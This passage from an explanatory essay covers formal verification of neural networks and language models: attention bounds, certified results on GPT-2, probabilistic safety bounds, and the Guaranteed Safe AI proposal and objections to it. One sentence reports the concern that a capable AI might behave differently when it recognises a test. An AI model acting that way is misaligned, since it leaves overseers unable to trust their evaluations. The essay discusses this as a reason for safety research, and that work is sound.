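Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508, an older international standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends formal methods for the most demanding systems but did not recommend using AI in them. They compared the 83 papers they reviewed with nine qualities from the standard. Most of the research concerned four of these, including correctness and fault tolerance. None of the papers dealt with common cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. For example, two backup networks on an aircraft could fail together if they were trained on the same faulty data.

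Regulators also need to know exactly what a proof is about. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the format in which verifiers receive networks, has no formal definition. Its documentation explains convolution, the central operation of most image networks, in one sentence with no formula. A working group has begun to write a stricter version for safety-related systems.

### Transformers and language models

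Language models are much further from formal guarantees. They are transformers, which represent each word or part of a word (a token) as a list of numbers. The network's attention heads determine how strongly each token should influence the others. A head calculates a score a_j for every token j and turns the scores into weights:

s_j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_S))

where S is the number of tokens. This function is called softmax. The weights are positive and always add up to 1.

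Attention is difficult to verify because each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network only multiplies its values by fixed weights. Suppose both quantities equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives −1 to 1. Softmax is also difficult because each attention weight depends on all the scores.

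The first verifiers for language networks adapted methods that had worked for images. *NLP Verification* (2024) groups them by whether they use intervals, zonotopes or randomised smoothing. Zonotopes give tighter bounds than intervals, and DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes, could handle much larger networks than an earlier verifier for transformers.

The largest recent results concern GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied its smallest version, with 124 million weights. They improved on earlier bounds by using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. In one of their examples, three weights have these limits:

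- s_1 is between 0.5 and 0.7
- s_2 is between 0.3 and 0.5
- s_3 is between 0.2 and 0.4

The first token always gets the most attention. The three weights must add up to 1, and their lower limits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 already do, so those are the only possible weights. The separate limits would allow s_1 and s_2 to both be 0.5, but s_3 is at least 0.2, so the total would be at least 1.2.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to two attention heads that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. They used 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice, and let every number in the input representation change by up to 0.0005. For one head, they proved that the token with the most attention stayed the same in all 60 sentences. For the other, they could prove this for only one sentence, a difference that inspecting the original sentences would not have revealed.

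They also verified the model's choice of next token, and reported no earlier result of this kind for a network of that size. In a larger version of GPT-2, with 355 million weights, they certified 41.1% of cases, at about 45 minutes each, and attacks failed in 90.9%, so the true share of cases that withstand any attack lies between those two figures.

Certificates from calculations that run through several layers are not sound by the strict definition, because the calculations use an error term estimated from samples and then enlarged as a precaution. A search of 450 cases found no counterexample. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, but on a small test network this bound was at least 75 times as large as the estimate.

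The permitted changes are also extremely small. At 0.001 to 0.002, they cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other sentence that a user could type. Similarly, the bound that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet in 2013 covered only the original photograph.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked the simplified networks that researchers train to explain what happens inside a language model. An explanation is trustworthy only if the simplified network computes nearly the same thing as the part it replaces, so they used a verifier to bound the difference between the two over larger regions that include synonyms. Training that took these bounds into account reduced the proven maximum difference by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2.

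But verifiers could not carry a set of possible inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region for each layer from the values their altered sentences produced there. Each layer has its own guarantee, but these guarantees do not yet combine into a proof about the whole model.

They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next token in 21% of cases. The model is not locally robust in those cases, so a better verifier would only confirm that. This may not be a defect, since two synonyms can reasonably lead to different continuations.

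Some open language models have about a trillion weights, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* concludes that solvers and over-approximations still work only for small networks, but predicts that individual properties will become provable for models with billions of weights.

The size of language models may be an easier problem than specifying what they should do. We usually want a language model to be truthful or to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody has written these requirements as a φ and a ψ. They are hard to define for the same reason a cat is, but on a larger scale.

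More modestly, *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a language model's answer to one prompt will satisfy a rule that a program can check, without analysing the model's weights. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree, which the verifier explores. Suppose it has found complete, acceptable answers with a total probability of 70%, and beginnings that already break the rule with a total of 20%. The remaining 10% is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 80%. Exploring further narrows the range. This works for models far too large for ordinary verifiers, but each prompt needs a new calculation.

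*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also concerns probabilities rather than robustness. It criticises earlier estimates of rare harmful behaviour for having no guarantee of accuracy. A chatbot with many millions of users would regularly produce even a one-in-a-million failure, so a reliable limit on how often it fails could be more useful than a proof about slightly altered inputs.

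### Can proof make advanced AI safe?

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors proposed a much more ambitious use of verification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Christian Szegedy of the adversarial-examples paper and Clark Barrett of Reluplex. They wanted AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, and described three parts that it would need:

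- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

Bak and Tran's analysis of the aircraft networks is a small example of the same idea. Their world model was a set of equations for how two aircraft move, and their specification was that the aircraft must not come too close to each other.

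Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a system that could cause a catastrophe, because the failures may be too rare to find and a capable AI might behave differently when it recognises a test. They also point out that a guarantee can avoid proofs about billions of weights. An AI could propose a plan or program with a proof of its safety, and a much simpler checker could reject anything without a valid proof. Marabou's checkable proofs rely on the same principle.

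The British research agency ARIA has backed this direction with a £59 million programme, initially led by Dalrymple. The programme's examples include balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good equations and clear safety limits.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in an August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof concerns symbols and rules, and that we have no complete set of rules for biology or human society. For example, to prove that nothing made by a DNA synthesis machine could harm anyone, we would need a model of what any DNA sequence can do in a human body. Even with perfect rules, he adds, we could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also doubts that AI will soon become good enough to remove these obstacles.

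Only part of that last doubt still holds. AI systems can now write long, computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so the work of writing proofs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. But a proof assistant cannot check whether a world model leaves out something important. The designers of ACAS Xu knew their subject well and still wrote a property they later decided was wrong.

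Supporters of guaranteed safety accept that any single world model may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues therefore studied systems that use many theories of the world at once. Their method blocks an action if a plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm. The mathematical guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, and nobody knows how to ensure that for an AI's effects on a whole society.

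The case for proof is therefore strongest where people can already describe the danger precisely, as with aircraft, electricity grids and computer code. An AI system too complex to verify could still be safe to use there if every action had to pass a check against a good world model. A proof would not mean much for a general assistant that advises millions of people, because much of the harm it could do depends on how people respond to what it writes, and no existing world model can predict that well enough.
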